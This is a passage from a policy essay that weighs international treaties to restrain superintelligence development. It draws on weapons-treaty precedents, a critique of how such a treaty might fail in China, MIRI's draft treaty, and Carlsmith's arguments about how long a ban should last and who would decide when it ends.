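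Aguirre thinks such countries needn't wait for a treaty. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he urges every country to exclude AI companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Europe's market is large enough for companies to care about losing access to it. But exclusion wouldn't stop a government project, or a company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than its European sales.

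Talks on autonomous weapons suggest how long such agreements usually take. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. If talks on superintelligence began now and moved at that speed, an agreement would be ready in the 2040s. Advocates expect fear to speed up negotiations, and it might if a serious accident convinced both governments at once.

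### How A Narrow Path might fail in China

In June 2025, Apart Research held a policy sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. The sprint produced Giftson T's critique. Another participant examined how the treaty would work inside China and found four problems.

ControlAI wants regulators to be independent of politicians, which China's political system makes unlikely. A Chinese regulator might start by overlooking minor underreporting and end up ignoring a dangerous project. The critic would instead rely on competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA works alongside national agencies under Party-led ministries.

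**Local governments.** Beijing rewards local officials for growth and investment, so they may protect a successful AI company. During the air-pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors, and stopped only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A treaty body could offer local authorities equipment and training, which would also let the body see what they were doing.

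**Companies.** A laboratory could evade the licensing threshold by training several models below it, partly on grey-market chips, and then merging them. Its internal review board might not object. The critic cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited Android flaws to collect users' data and interfere with rivals, with little resistance from inside the company. Aguirre's method of counting computation would cover merged models only if regulators knew about all the parts.

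China's government has more reason to comply with the treaty while it needs foreign chips. Once China can make its own, it will have less to lose by leaving. *A Narrow Path* addresses this problem only in Phase 1, after countries have passed their bans. The critic would offer rewards from the beginning, such as access to advanced chips, senior roles in the joint laboratory and a share of the profits from any safe AGI.

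Other countries have these problems too. American presidents can put pressure on regulators, and American states compete for data centres. The critic also suggests that the United States and its leading companies may currently be the greater obstacle, and Trump's speeches since then support that view. The loss of leverage over chips is the most serious problem because better drafting can't fix it. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but a twenty-year ban would have to continue after they catch up.

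### Three weapons treaties

| Treaty | Main negotiations | Inspection | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years | The IAEA checks nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons | Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991; North Korea cheated, left and tested a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 3 years | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
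| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About 12 years | Routine visits, plus challenge inspections at short notice | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

The biological treaty was quick to negotiate partly because it had no inspectors. Carlsmith blames this lack of verification for the Soviet programme, which involved many facilities and lasted for years. The chemical treaty took much longer, partly because it was hard to let inspectors into commercial factories without exposing trade secrets. A treaty on AI would have the same difficulty, since the most valuable secrets are in the data centres that inspectors would need to visit.

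MIRI's draft treaty makes challenge inspections easier to block than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, so one country can't block an inspection by itself. MIRI's draft would require consensus, which gives the United States and China each a veto. The two governments might refuse to sign a treaty with a stricter rule, but the convention's members accepted one.

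The treaties also required less of states than a ban on superintelligence would. The nuclear treaty let five powers keep their bombs, and by the 1990s the major powers saw limited military value in chemical weapons. A superintelligence that its owner could control would be worth more than any weapon, so a government confident of controlling one would find it much harder to give up.

Advocates can fairly reply that imperfect treaties still help. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. But the world survived North Korea getting the bomb. If one escaped superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that only reduces the number of projects would delay the disaster rather than prevent it, though the delay would still be worth having if researchers used it well.

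### What restraint could buy, and what it could cost

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably use controls on computing power to prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades, mainly because algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A project with 1% takes about four and a half years. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain, which would shorten these times to about 1.3 and 2.6 years. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

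Even a few years' delay could be valuable, because researchers would probably make the easiest safety discoveries first. Carlsmith weighs this gain against the deaths and other risks that continue during the wait. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, concludes that a pause of more than a few years is generally too long.

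Carlsmith worries most that restraint will concentrate power. An aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but great powers have no neutral body to regulate their AI projects this way. They might therefore merge their projects into one, as ControlAI's GUARD would do in part, or let one country enforce the rules through military dominance. Whoever ran the merged project or enforced the rules could abuse that power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies, requiring transparency and giving their powers an expiry date. He also accepts the advocates' reply that unrestrained development could give dangerous power to a company or a government.

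Restraint can also help less careful actors. A company that drops out of the race leaves it to those that stay, and a democracy that slows down may lose its lead to an authoritarian rival. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety movement have been too reluctant to admit this. MIRI's reply that nobody can win such a race is convincing if the risk of extinction is 95%, but much less so if it is 20%.

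Carlsmith still supports building the ability to stop. But he thinks people concerned about AI should not give up technical safety research to work only for a ban, because a ban that lasts a few years is useful only if someone does that research in the meantime.

### Who would decide that a ban is over?

MIRI's draft lets either the United States or China block a relaxation of the restrictions. But either can also leave, and a great power that left could refuse to give up its chip clusters. So although the draft seems to give the decision to the more cautious of the two governments, in practice the less cautious one would decide unless the other was prepared to use force.

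A joint decision also requires information that rivals don't want to share. To approve a new system, an international panel would need to know how it was built. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed such a panel would reach China, where it could help a secret project break the ban. The countries could pool their secrets, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also refuse all approvals, which is simpler but leaves no way to end the ban. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation might let a panel check a system without seeing everything, though nobody has shown that this would work.

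Even scientists who agreed on the facts might disagree about when to end the ban. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 40% today and research halves it every five years. Each year of research then removes about 13% of the remaining risk. On Carlsmith's figures, someone who counts only the 0.75% yearly death rate should end the ban after about 14 years, when the remaining risk is just under 6%, while someone who counts only the 0.1% yearly risk to civilization should wait about 28 years, until it is below 1%. The difference comes from how much weight each gives to future generations, which a scientific panel has no special authority to decide.

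Carlsmith therefore objects to standards such as formal proof or near-total consensus, which leave out the harm that waiting could do. He prefers approval in stages. Each increase in capability would require new evidence, and the standards could change if secret projects were catching up. Advocates of prohibition can reply that governments would be tempted to lower such standards whenever they felt threatened, and that a simple ban is easier to defend. A treaty could reduce that danger by fixing the tests for the first stage before the ban begins, when neither government knows which of them will want the ban lifted first.
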